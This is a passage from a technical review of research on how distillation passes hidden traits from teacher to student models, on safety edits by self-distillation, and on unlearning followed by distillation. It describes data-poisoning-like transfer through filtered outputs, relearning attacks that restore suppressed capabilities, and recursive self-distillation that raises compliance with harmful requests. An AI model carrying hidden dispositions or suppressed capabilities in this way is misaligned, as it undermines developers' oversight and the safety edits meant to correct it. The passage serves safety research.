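| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain among those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo, about 1 billion parameters** | | |
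| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| Different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Across sizes and families** | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row shows more transfer than chance would produce. With different initial weights and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 runs beat all their controls. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the labels of students and controls, the count was at or below 586 in 95% of the shuffles. Transfer therefore does not strictly require shared initial weights or a shared architecture.

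The gains between unrelated models are mostly tiny, though, and the medians exclude runs that failed to beat their controls. A gain of 0.8 points can double the probability of an animal that started below 1%, but it will rarely change an answer. Some gains were much larger: for dogs, for example, the median was 5.6 points and the best run gained 61.1.

Sharing initial weights clearly helped transfer in Pythia but made no detectable difference in OLMo. Even in Pythia, it helped much less than sharing a finished model. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M from the original initial weights, on the same data in the same order and with the same nominal settings. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders, presumably because small numerical differences from using other hardware built up over the run. A safety edit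 by self-distillation falls in the "same model" rows.

A weak result in one pairing does not show that the teacher is harmless. Using saved copies of the same model from different points in pretraining, Tang and colleagues found that transfer from teacher copy t to student copy s was approximately a product:

transfer(t, s) ≈ a(t) × b(s)

The term a(t) is how well a copy passes on a preference, and b(s) is how readily a copy takes one up. The formula explained 85% to 97% of the variation in the Pythia models. The two abilities develop at different times, so some copies teach well but learn badly. Teachers made from Pythia-160M at step 85,000 changed later copies more than they changed the copy they came from.

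### Number frequencies

Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the signal depends on context. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies. Then they took lists written by the unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies, so that no number depended on the request or on its neighbours. Students trained on these artificial lists still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as students trained on the teacher's real lists, across three versions of Pythia-160M and four animals. In OLMo the figure was 5% to 36%.

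This is surprising because shuffling nearly eliminated transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. It may be partly because the Pythia teachers in this test had learned to stop early and wrote only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per reply on average, which left little order to destroy. Reply length cannot fully explain the result, since the strong OLMo teachers also wrote mostly single numbers and their artificial lists worked much less well. Models probably differ in how much of the signal lies in overall frequencies and how much in choices that depend on context.

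Transfer depended on which numbers were frequent. When the researchers kept the shape of the distribution but reassigned the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons.

### Soft labels and the word "bear"

Tang and colleagues' other main experiment used on-policy distillation with soft labels. The teacher trained on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention in passing how widely people love bears. This raised Pythia-160M's average probability for "bear" in the test sentences from 0.1% to 27.6%. The student then continued ordinary passages of text, and the loss was the reverse KL between its predictions and the teacher's over the whole vocabulary. The passages did not mention animals, and a filter excluded any continuation that did. Control students learned from a teacher trained on similar documents without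 animals.

Transfer through continuations was faster and more consistent than through number lists. After about 5,000 continuations, every student preferred its teacher's animal more than its control did, with median gains of 9 to 31 points depending on the animal. Sharing a model with the teacher no longer gave an advantage. Among Pythia-160M variants, students learned about as much from teachers with different initial weights, data order or corpus. Across sizes and families, the preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The four failures all paired a large teacher with the smallest student. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student learned more from the different model than from a teacher built from its own base model.

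The likely reason is that soft labels include the teacher's probability for the word "bear" itself, even though the text never mentions bears. After its training, the teacher ranked tokens related to bears among its ten most likely more than a hundred times as often as before. A student that matches these probabilities is learning to say "bear", and this doesn't depend on any special effect of shared weights.

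To test this, Tang and colleagues kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and removed 43 animal names from both models' outputs before computing the forward KL loss. Transfer fell sharply. Some remained when the teacher and student were the same model, but almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. So most of the preference passed through the animal names, and only the small remainder seems to have depended on the teacher and student being the same model. However, the comparison includes only one pair of different models. Words such as "cub" and "grizzly" also stayed in the loss, so some of the remaining transfer may have come through words related to bears.

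Keeping fewer tokens in the loss does not by itself prevent transfer. When the animal names were left in, transfer was strongest with only the 5 to 30 most likely tokens included. The student minimizes this truncated loss by giving each included token the teacher's probability for it divided by the teacher's total probability for all the included tokens. For example, if the teacher gives "bear" 0.02 and the ten included tokens 0.5 in total, the student's target for "bear" is 0.04, twice the teacher's value. This may be why truncation strengthened the preference. Truncation also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

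The preference was detectable in the student's own writing. In a set of runs with four animals, the filter rejected about 25% of the continuations by students of biased teachers, mostly for naming the target animal or something associated with it, compared with about 4% of those by the controls. A developer who reads what the student writes during on-policy training could notice such a change, at least for a trait as easy to spot as a favourite animal.

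The teacher's stated preference predicted transfer less reliably here than with number lists. Teachers whose documents mentioned bears near the beginning had about as strong a preference for bears as those whose documents mentioned them near the end, but passed on far less of it. Documents written in the first person produced the most biased teachers and the least transfer.

### The dispute over shared initialisation

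Researchers who disagree about whether teacher and student must share a model are partly studying different signals. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues that they must, because the teacher acts almost like a random network when it turns a preference into numbers, and only a student with the same internal structures can recover the preference from them. Measurements in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* support this view. A model's own vector for a trait helped it predict lists it had written with that trait, while OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

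Reports of strong transfer between model families often involve ordinary prose. In an experiment called phantom transfer, Draganov and colleagues (2026) had a teacher with a hidden preference answer everyday instructions, then removed any answer that seemed to refer to that preference. Students from other families still acquired it. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that the answers contained faint traces of the preference, which people and language models can often identify. A model from any family can learn from such traces.

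Filtered numbers are a cleaner test. Using them with small models, Tang and colleagues showed that transfer does not strictly require a shared base model. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. For sampled text, a shared model still has a large practical advantage. In the two extreme Pythia cases, the median gain was 35.3 points with a shared model and 0.8 without one.

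### Optimisers, adapters and gentle training

A similar dispute concerns how the student trains. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every weight's gradient by the same learning rate. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam also rescale each weight's update according to the usual size of its gradients. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that SGD failed to transfer preferences in three language models, even when it reached a similarly low training loss. The paper proposes that a small group of parameters with very large gradients outweighs the weak pull towards the teacher's vector. Freezing those parameters and giving all the others a common scale allowed the preference to transfer.

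But Nief and colleagues got transfer with SGD. Tang and colleagues did too, after raising the learning rate to several hundred times the best value for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and Feng and colleagues did by using more data. Adaptive optimisers therefore make transfer easier but aren't necessary for it.

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

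W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The matrices B and A are thin, so the addition can change W₀ in only r independent directions, where r is the rank. The constant α scales the change. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that the transfer was an artefact of LoRA.

Feng and colleagues dispute this. Low ranks need higher learning rates, and when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and weakened as rank increased. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. Tang and colleagues, however, saw transfer in Pythia-160M with only 10,000 lists using full fine-tuning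 with SGD. With AdamW, they saw none at any of the eight learning rates they tried.

Feng and colleagues also found that transfer increased with penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values, and with additional distinct examples. Their explanation is that a constrained student has to find a simple change that fits all the lists, and the teacher's preference is such a change. The small, constrained updates that limit forgetting may therefore also make a safety edit more likely to pass on a hidden preference. Their transfer figures come from the learning rate at which each kind of student showed the strongest preference, so they describe how strong transfer can get, not what a typical training run would produce.

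### How far the small models can be trusted

The evidence that shared initialisation is not strictly necessary comes largely from models of 160 million to about 1 billion parameters. The on-policy experiments include a few larger models, with students of up to 2.8 billion parameters and one teacher of 6.9 billion. The comparisons required small models because pretraining a large model repeatedly just to change its initial weights would be too expensive. But Tang and colleagues used base models, which continue text and have not been trained as assistants, while developers usually apply safety edits to chat models.

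The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer would probably reject such a student, although a weaker effect could be detected much earlier in training. Training barely harmed the OLMo students.

Results from one model do not carry over reliably to another. Llama students often learn nothing from lists that contain a recoverable signal. Training only the first language layer is enough in some text-only models, but *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that it did not reproduce the effect in a model that also processes images. The traits studied are also simple. Tang and colleagues studied favourite animals, with a few tests on trees and colours, and a single word reveals each of these. No single word reveals a readiness to cheat or flatter, so such a trait would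 be harder to remove from a loss and harder to find with a filter.

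## Safety edits that train a model on its own altered outputs

Researchers deliberately gave the owl-loving teachers their trait. In an ordinary safety edit, the developer adds only the intended change, either by altering the teacher's outputs or by putting an instruction in its prompt. Everything else in those outputs comes from the model the developer is trying to fix. Unlearning is the simpler case, because a formula can describe the alteration exactly.

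### Unlearning with edited logits

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop reciting a private address it has memorised. An early method, gradient ascent, maximises the usual training loss on the memorised text instead of minimising it. This loss has no maximum, because a token's probability can always move closer to zero. Training therefore keeps lowering the text's probability after the model has stopped reciting it, which eventually ruins the model's ability to write coherently.

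*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the training an end point. It runs the original model over the text to be forgotten and records the logits at each position. It then subtracts a constant γ from the logit of the token that comes next in the text and leaves the other logits unchanged. A softmax turns the result into a soft label for the student, and training settles once the student matches it.

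On GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, UNDIAL with γ = 3 reduced the overlap between the model's continuations and the memorised text from 0.202 to 0.111. MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human text, fell only from 0.718 to 0.674. Gradient ascent reduced the overlap to a similar 0.092, but MAUVE dropped to 0.119. Raising γ to 30 cut UNDIAL's overlap to 0.013 but also lowered MAUVE to 0.437.

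Subtracting γ from a token's logit divides its odds by e^γ, so the right value of γ depends on how firmly the model has memorised the token. With γ = 3, a token with probability 0.70 drops to about 0.10, but one with probability 0.999 only drops to 0.98.

Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, avoid this problem by always giving the forgotten token a target probability of 1/|V|, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If h(i) is the logit of token i and k is the token to be forgotten, its new logit is

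h̃(k) = log [Σᵢ≠ₖ exp(h(i)) / (|V| − 1)],

and the other logits stay as they are. In terms of the model's probabilities p, the target T is

T(k) = 1/|V|

T(i) = [p(i) / (1 − p(k))] × (|V| − 1)/|V| for every other token i.

For example, a model might give the four tokens in its vocabulary probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, where the first token is to be forgotten. The other three probabilities average 0.10. Replacing 0.70 with this average gives weights of 0.10, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, which sum to 0.40. Dividing each weight by 0.40 gives the target probabilities of 0.25, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.10.

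The probabilities of the last three tokens keep their proportions by design. The ideal target would be the output of a model retrained without the unwanted text, but retraining is usually too expensive. Vasilev and colleagues argue that such a model would differ little from the existing one, because the text to be forgotten is a small part of the training data. The existing model's relative probabilities for the other tokens would then be a good estimate of the retrained model's. But the formula also preserves any unwanted tendencies in those probabilities. If the second token started a flattering reply and the third a plain one, the odds between them would be 10 to 3 both before and after the edit.

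Unilogit also differs from UNDIAL in that it uses the reverse KL and recomputes the target from the current student at every step. When the developer has a retain set, meaning examples of what the model should still know, a second term keeps the student close to the original model on those examples. Vasilev and colleagues found that Unilogit achieved a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than UNDIAL on a benchmark of BBC news articles and on another about famous people.

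*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) edits only some positions in a memorised passage, because the model has no reason to forget the punctuation and common words. It ranks the positions by the probability that the model gives to the actual next token and edits those with the lowest probabilities, where names, dates and other specifics mostly fall. The target excludes the memorised token at those positions and is the original model's unchanged distribution everywhere else. The unedited positions take the place of a retain set. A stronger version also excludes the most likely alternatives at the edited positions, because the student could otherwise express the same fact in other words.

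On an 8-billion-parameter model that had memorised facts about particular entities, SHRED cut the overlap with the original text from 1.000 to 0.113, compared with 0.119 for a model retrained without those facts. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 0.501 to 0.512. On news articles, overlap fell from 0.584 to 0.202, but the score for related knowledge that the model should have kept also fell, from 0.552 to 0.389. Hu and colleagues report that SHRED also withstands relearning attacks.

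### Refusal training with an instructed teacher

A formula for refusals would be hard to write, because a refusal can begin in many ways and no single token needs to go. Fu and colleagues use an instruction instead. Their method, OPSA, is on-policy self-distillation in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the model that sees a safety instruction before the prompt. The student answers without the instruction and learns to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities at every position. With cᵢ again standing for everything before position i, the loss is

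Loss = Σᵢ KL(T(· | instruction, cᵢ) ‖ S(· | cᵢ)), with x drawn from the student.

This is the forward KL. The main experiments average it equally with the reverse KL, because the forward KL alone produced more needless refusals.

For harmful prompts, the teacher's instruction allows only a brief refusal, with no safer version of the answer, academic discussion or partial help. For harmless prompts, a second instruction requires a direct answer without refusals or safety disclaimers.

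To choose the refusal instruction, Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidates. They scored each by its teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which the instruction changes the model's answer from unsafe to safe. On Qwen3-0.6B, a mild instruction had a flip rate of 11%, and the chosen one had a rate of 77.5%. In small training runs with 96 harmful prompts, students trained with the mild instruction gave harmful answers to 73.0% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, compared with 5.1% for students trained with the chosen instruction. But the chosen instruction also raised refusals on a set of harmless prompts from 0.3% to 23.5%.

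The full runs used 40,000 prompts and five reasoning models. The safety score in the table is 100 minus the average of five rates, three for harmful answers and two for needless refusals. ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues' method, fine-tunes a model on filtered text that it wrote when instructed to refuse.

| Model | Original | ThinkSafe | OPSA | OPSA's gain over ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.76 | 69.23 | 78.08 | +8.85 |
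| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.78 | 82.69 | 88.18 | +5.49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.42 | 89.85 | 92.90 | +3.05 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 66.98 | 90.80 | 93.12 | +2.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.28 | 96.08 | 96.38 | +0.30 |

On R1-Distill-1.5B, needless refusals were lower with OPSA than with ThinkSafe (6.30% against 13.89%), and so were harmful answers (32.33% against 42.02%). Fu and colleagues attribute the gain to training on the student's own answers with soft labels. However, OPSA's teacher was also told to help with harmless prompts, while ThinkSafe used the model's plain answers to them, so the extra instruction may account for some of the difference in needless refusals.

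To find out where in an answer the instruction matters, Fu and colleagues took 500 answers by Qwen3-0.6B to harmful prompts. At each token, they measured the KL divergence between the model with the instruction and the model without it. The divergence was highest in the first 10 tokens and faded after about the 30th. It was especially large at "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", which often begin compliant answers, and at formatting marks such as those around a title.

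### The gradient where teacher and student agree

The loss determines which of the teacher's habits the student can pick up. As in the bird example, the derivative of the forward KL with respect to the student's logit for token v is S(v) − T(v). For the reverse KL, it is

S(v) × [log(S(v)/T(v)) − KL(S‖T)].

Both are zero for every token when the two distributions match.

In OPSA, the student starts as the same model as the teacher but without the instruction, so at the first update S − T is the effect of the instruction with the sign reversed. Suppose the model begins its answer to "Is my business plan any good?" with "Brilliant" 60% of the time, and the instruction doesn't change that. The derivative is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0, so training leaves the flattery as it was. If the instruction also makes the teacher curt, so that the probability of "Brilliant" drops to 0.50, the derivative is 0.10 and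 gradient descent makes the student less flattering. An instruction that made the teacher warmer would have the opposite effect. Anything the instruction changes can transfer to the student, including changes the developer never thought about.

In the four-token example, the derivatives of the forward KL with respect to the logits are 0.45 for the forgotten token and −0.30, −0.09 and −0.06 for the others. Training therefore lowers the forgotten token's logit and raises the others in proportion to the probabilities they already had.

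SHRED's loss, as Hu and colleagues write it, compares teacher and student only over a list of likely tokens that excludes the removed one. The two models start out identical over that list, so the loss would begin at zero and the student would never change. Since their students did forget, the code presumably keeps the removed token in the comparison.

A habit can change even when its derivative is zero, because all positions share the same weights. An update that teaches refusals can also lower the probability of "Brilliant" from 0.60 to 0.55. If the training prompts include questions about business plans, the derivative there becomes −0.05 and later updates push the probability back up. A frozen teacher therefore pulls the student back towards old habits on the prompts that training covers. On other prompts nothing corrects the change, and whether a habit persists depends on how the refusal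 updates generalise.

### Changes of style

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, examined what a refusal instruction changes besides refusals. About 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence between student and teacher. They classified these tokens by comparing the student's most likely word with the teacher's. In some pairs, the teacher's word moves the response towards a refusal ("First" becomes "But") or towards considering the risk ("make" becomes "check"). Other pairs include an explicit word such as "illegal".

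The remaining pairs, which had no apparent connection to safety, were function words and punctuation, task-specific substitutions, or the same word with a different probability. They made up 71.0% of the high-divergence tokens and 51.7% of those tokens' KL divergence, so by this measure more than half of the strongest training signal concerned something other than the refusal.

EOPSA leaves such tokens out of the loss. Before training, a language model compiles lists of safety-related words from a separate set of harmful prompts, and the training code looks up each pair of words in these lists. EOPSA also cuts the student's answers short early in training, because the teacher's scores are less useful for late tokens. The further the student has got into a harmful answer, the less likely the instructed teacher is to redirect it.

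On Qwen3-1.7B, EOPSA trained on an average of 7.4 tokens per answer, compared with 797 for OPSA. The share of harmful requests that the model handled safely rose from 88.71% to 91.15%, and needless refusals fell from 10.60% to 6.20%. The average reasoning score was 61.73, compared with 59.94 for OPSA and 62.79 for the original model. But on a 7-billion-parameter R1 model, needless refusals rose from 12.60% to 14.60%.

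To separate the effects of the two changes, Liu and colleagues also tested shortened answers without the word filter. Adding the filter raised safety by 5.04 points and reasoning by 1.24 points. The safety gain is convincing, but the reasoning gain is harder to trust because scores on single benchmarks had standard deviations of up to 3.5 points between runs.

The most revealing experiment trained a separate student on each kind of token. The original model handled 54.41% of harmful requests safely.

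| Tokens in the loss | Requests handled safely |
|---|---|
| **Related to safety** | |
| Shift towards considering risk | 89.32% |
| Explicit risk words | 83.94% |
| Turn towards refusal | 77.97% |
| **No apparent relation to safety** | |
| Same word, different probability | 79.27% |
| Substitutions specific to the task | 79.12% |
| Function words and punctuation | 75.63% |

Training only on positions where both models' most likely token was a function word or punctuation still raised safety by 21 points. One likely reason is that the loss at each position covers the full vocabulary. Even where "the" is the most likely token for both models, the teacher may give "cannot" a higher probability than the student does, much as Tang and colleagues' teachers passed on "bear" through text that didn't mention bears. The word lists made refusal training more efficient but did not confine the refusals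 to the listed words. I would not expect a similar list to keep an unwanted habit out of the student.

### Policies, steering vectors and translations

Other methods keep the same basic procedure but change the source of the teacher's behaviour. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts a written safety policy in the teacher's prompt. A stronger language model writes requests that would break the policy, and a filter keeps those for which the policy changes the model's answer most. The student then learns from its own answers with the reverse KL.

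On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 31.52% to 6.95%. The score on XSTest, which tests whether a model still answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell from 94.4 to 88.8. The average score on knowledge and mathematics tests rose slightly.

The filter scores a request by how much more probability the student assigns to its own answer than to the teacher's. A difference in tone raises this score just as a difference in safety does, so the filter may favour requests on which the policy also changes the teacher's style. A long policy document can also cause more unplanned changes than a short instruction.

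Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, address a different problem, that models that refuse a request in English often comply with it in a less common language. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to about 95% of the Swahili prompts in one benchmark. The teacher sees the prompt in English and the target language, and is told to reason in English and answer in the target language. The student sees only the prompt in the target language. Training covered English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and safety also improved in other languages.

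Their loss gives more weight to tokens that the teacher considers likely and the student considers unlikely. This increases the weight on the words of a refusal, but it would also increase the weight on any other change to which the teacher assigns high probability, such as a switch to reasoning in English.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) adds a steering vector for refusal to the teacher's activations instead of giving it an instruction. The vector makes the teacher refuse harmful and harmless prompts alike. The method then finds the 50 tokens that the vector promotes most consistently and sums the reverse KL over those tokens only. With 100 harmful prompts, the average rate of harmful answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, and its average score on general tests rose from 68.90 to 69.17.

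Of these methods, SafeSteer gives the student the least information about the teacher's other tendencies. If the vector also changed the teacher's relative probabilities for "Brilliant" and "Decent", and neither word is among the 50 tokens, that change would not enter the loss. Training could still cause side effects through shared weights, and it could change any tendency that involves the 50 tokens.

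The zero-gradient argument also fails under this restriction, because a sum over part of the vocabulary is no longer a KL divergence. Let m be the total probability of the 50 tokens. Where teacher and student agree, the derivative for one of these tokens is S(v)(1 − m), which is positive, so training lowers its logit, while the derivative for any other token is −m S(v), so training raises its logit. The loss therefore makes refusal words slightly less likely at positions where the teacher would change nothing. This effect is tiny when m is close to zero, and the measured rate of harmful answers still fell, so the steering vector's influence outweighed it.

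### Drift on a fixed set of samples

With soft labels, the derivative is exactly zero wherever the two models agree, while with sampled text it is zero only on average. ThinkSafe, for example, collects the original model's plain answers to harmless prompts and fine-tunes the model on them, together with the refusals. If the model sampled new answers before every update, the derivatives for the harmless prompts would average to zero.

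But the answers are fixed, so after the first update they come from an earlier version of the model. If each prompt has only one answer in the set, the loss on it is lowest when the student gives that answer a probability of 1. Repeated passes therefore raise the probability of whatever answer the model happened to generate the first time.

Training a model on a sample of its own outputs can, by chance, make a rare disposition disappear or become more common. Suppose a habit appears in 1% of a model's replies. A set of 100 replies has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no example of it, and training on such a set would tend to make the habit rarer. If the set happens to contain three examples, training would tend to make the habit more common. Larger sets reduce the effect of chance.

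Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also causes drift. If a disposition depends on weights that don't affect the model's outputs on the samples, no gradient counteracts the shrinking.

When the company Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own outputs, the model's score on an instruction-following benchmark fell. Fu and colleagues found similar evidence of damage in a comparison on Qwen3-0.6B. ThinkSafe lowered the average reasoning score from 51.72 to 44.32, while OPSA, which has the student write new answers during training, lowered it to 47.98. However, the ThinkSafe students also learned refusals from fixed text, so drift on the harmless answers can explain only part of the loss.

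### Teachers that change with the student

OPSA's teacher stays frozen, but *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies what happens when each updated student becomes the next teacher. The experiments used 20 harmful prompts that Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-14B either refused or answered safely. The teacher saw a short harmless cue with each prompt, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", but the student did not. Adding these cues to the original models' prompts either lowered their compliance with harmful requests or left it unchanged.

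Repeated training had the opposite effect. Compliance was measured on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that did not include the training prompts. When the teacher wrote the text and the cue was "Excellent", compliance rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3-14B and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4-14B. When the student wrote the text, the same cue raised compliance to between 47% and 57%, and the owl cue raised it to 73% in Qwen3-14B. A control cue, "Do not help with my request", lowered compliance or left it about the same. These figures show the effect at its peak, because they come from the point in each run where the models did worst on two safety benchmarks.

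Neither the original model nor its first teacher had this disposition. A simple calculation suggests how a moving teacher could produce it. Suppose the cue raises the log-odds of a compliant opening by 0.1, too little to show up in a compliance test. A student of a frozen teacher would acquire only that 0.1. If each student becomes the next teacher, the cue adds another 0.1 every round. After 30 rounds the total is 3.0, which multiplies the odds by about 20. A cue's effect is unlikely to stay constant while the weights change, so the calculation shows only that small shifts can accumulate.

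Abdel Sadek and colleagues also replaced the fixed cue with a simulated user who accepted and praised the model's refusals. Compliance in Qwen3-14B still rose to as much as 64%.

Harmless training prompts caused the problem only when the researchers searched for those whose updates would most favour harmful answers, not when they chose prompts at random. Compliance then reached 83% in Qwen3-14B after training on the selected prompts. An ordinary training set is unlikely to consist of such prompts.

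Fu and colleagues suggest periodically updating OPSA's teacher with an average of the student's weights as a possible extension. That would remove the fixed reference point, and anyone who tries it should monitor compliance throughout training.

Unilogit also recomputes its target as the student changes, but the edit stops once the forgotten token's probability reaches 1/|V|, because the target then equals the student's current output. If an update to the shared weights shifts the proportions among the other tokens' probabilities, the next target copies the shifted proportions, and only the retain set, if there is one, can restore the original ones.

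### Dispositions that the tests leave out

The evaluations in these papers follow the purpose of each edit.

| Method | How the teacher's outputs differ | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Lower logit for the memorised token | Memorisation, language quality, general ability |
| Unilogit | Memorised token set to 1/\|V\| | Forgetting, retained knowledge |
| SHRED | Memorised token removed at selected positions | Forgetting, general ability, privacy, relearning |
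| OPSA and EOPSA | Safety instruction | Harmful answers, needless refusals, reasoning and programming |
| PolicyAlign | Written safety policy | Harmful answers, needless refusals, general ability |
| SafeSteer | Steering vector for refusal | Harmful answers, general ability |
| Multilingual self-distillation | English prompt and reasoning instruction | Harmful answers in ten languages, general ability |

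None of these evaluations includes a separate test for an unrelated disposition such as flattery or cheating. SHRED comes closest, because one of its benchmarks includes TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. But that result is averaged with four other measures, so a change in one habit would be hard to see. Liu and colleagues measured changes of style in the training signal, which is different from testing whether the trained student has a new habit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did measure a disposition they had not cued, but they were studying repeated self-distillation, not a safety edit.

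On harmless prompts, OPSA's instruction to the teacher forbids safety disclaimers. A student could therefore become less likely to warn someone who asks about two medicines that are dangerous together. Fu and colleagues' test for needless refusals would count the answer as a success with or without the warning, but it would be easy to test whether the student still gives one.

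## Unlearning followed by distillation into a damaged or fresh network

The edits in the last section all start from the model's existing weights and change them slightly, so whatever an edit doesn't touch is likely to stay. A developer who worries about this can instead distil the edited model into a network without the old weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether this leaves an unwanted capability behind. (They are a different group from the Lee and colleagues who developed ThinkSafe.)

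### Oracle matching

Their first experiment, called oracle matching, measures how much of a capability can survive in a model whose outputs show no sign of it:

1. Train an original model on both wanted and unwanted data.
2. Train a second model, the oracle, on the wanted data only.
3. Train a copy of the original model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities.
4. Train a randomly initialised network to match them too.
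5. Fine-tune the oracle and both students on the unwanted material and compare how quickly they pick it up.

The last step is a relearning attack, which tests whether training erased a capability or only suppressed it. The oracle is the best possible target for an unlearning method because it was never trained on the unwanted data.

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment in two settings, with small models built like Google's Gemma 2. In the first, English was the wanted language and Korean the unwanted one. The original model had 100 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens, half of them Korean. In the second, a 300-million-parameter model learned arithmetic from equations and word problems. Addition and subtraction were the wanted skills, and multiplication and division were unwanted.

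Both students trained with the forward KL on text that included the unwanted material, so they learned to be as bad at Korean or multiplication as the oracle. Their divergence from the oracle fell close to zero. The relearning attack then fine-tuned each model for up to 500 steps. In the Korean setting, this used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text in the original model's pretraining. The attacker could choose the best of ten learning rates.

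The student that began as the original model quickly recovered the unwanted capability, while the fresh student relearned it slowly, at about the same rate as the oracle.

A network with two weights, a and b, and output abx shows how this can happen. Suppose two copies both have b = 0, so they output zero for every x, but a is 2 in the first and 0.1 in the second. We then train each copy to output 2 when x = 1, using half the squared error and a step size of 0.25. The gradient with respect to b is (ab − 2)a, which is −4 in the first copy and −0.2 in the second. After one step, b is 1 in the first copy, which outputs 2, and 0.05 in the second, which outputs 0.005. The first copy reached the target in one step because it still had a useful weight a, which training only had to reconnect.

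The students' outputs matched only approximately, and only on the kind of text used in training. But a developer who compared the students on that text would have had little reason to prefer one over the other. The weights had clearly retained the capability that came back so quickly, and it took further training to reveal it.

### Unlearn-and-Distill

A developer who had an oracle could simply deploy it. Unlearn-and-Distill replaces the oracle with a suppressed model, which has been trained with ordinary unlearning not to show the capability. The developer then trains a randomly initialised network to match the suppressed model's probabilities on the pretraining text.

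Lee and colleagues tried three ways of suppressing the capability. GradDiff raises the loss on unwanted text while keeping it low on wanted text. MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on unwanted text, and RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on such text. With MaxEnt, the loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38 nats per token, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.45, so the suppressed model predicted Korean barely better than uniform guessing would.

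For every suppression method in both settings, the distilled student resisted relearning better than the suppressed model. In some cases it was nearly as resistant as a model trained from scratch on data without the unwanted material. Training from scratch requires a developer to find all of that material, whereas suppression needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the suppression was poor and the distilled student relearned quickly. Lee and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained a small teacher not to tell children's stories involving trees and distilled it into a fresh student. Fine-tuning easily restored the ability. Their explanation is that a teacher's logits can reveal enough about a capability for a student to learn it, even if the capability doesn't appear in the teacher's text. Tang and colleagues'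 students learned "bear" in the same way. Distilling into a fresh student therefore protects it only against things that are absent from the teacher's probabilities.

### UNDO

Training a fresh network on the whole pretraining corpus is expensive. Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO) saves some of the cost by starting the student from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

1. **Unlearn.** Suppress the capability with an ordinary method, which gives weights θ_suppressed.
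2. **Noise.** Make a copy and replace its weights with

   θ = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN.

N is random noise of the kind used to initialise new networks, except that its values for the biases are zero. α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old weights to remove, and β controls the size of the noise.
3. **Distil.** Train the damaged copy to match the undamaged suppressed model, until it reaches 95% of that model's performance on the wanted tasks or has trained on the whole pretraining corpus once.

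For example, if a weight is 0.80 and its noise value is −0.50, then with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 the new weight is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.50) = 0.29.

Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale where 0 is the suppressed model and 1 is a model trained on filtered data:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed).

P is performance on the unwanted task after a relearning attack. If the attack brought the suppressed model to 90% accuracy at multiplication, the filtered model to 50% and the UNDO student to 70%, robustness would be 0.5.

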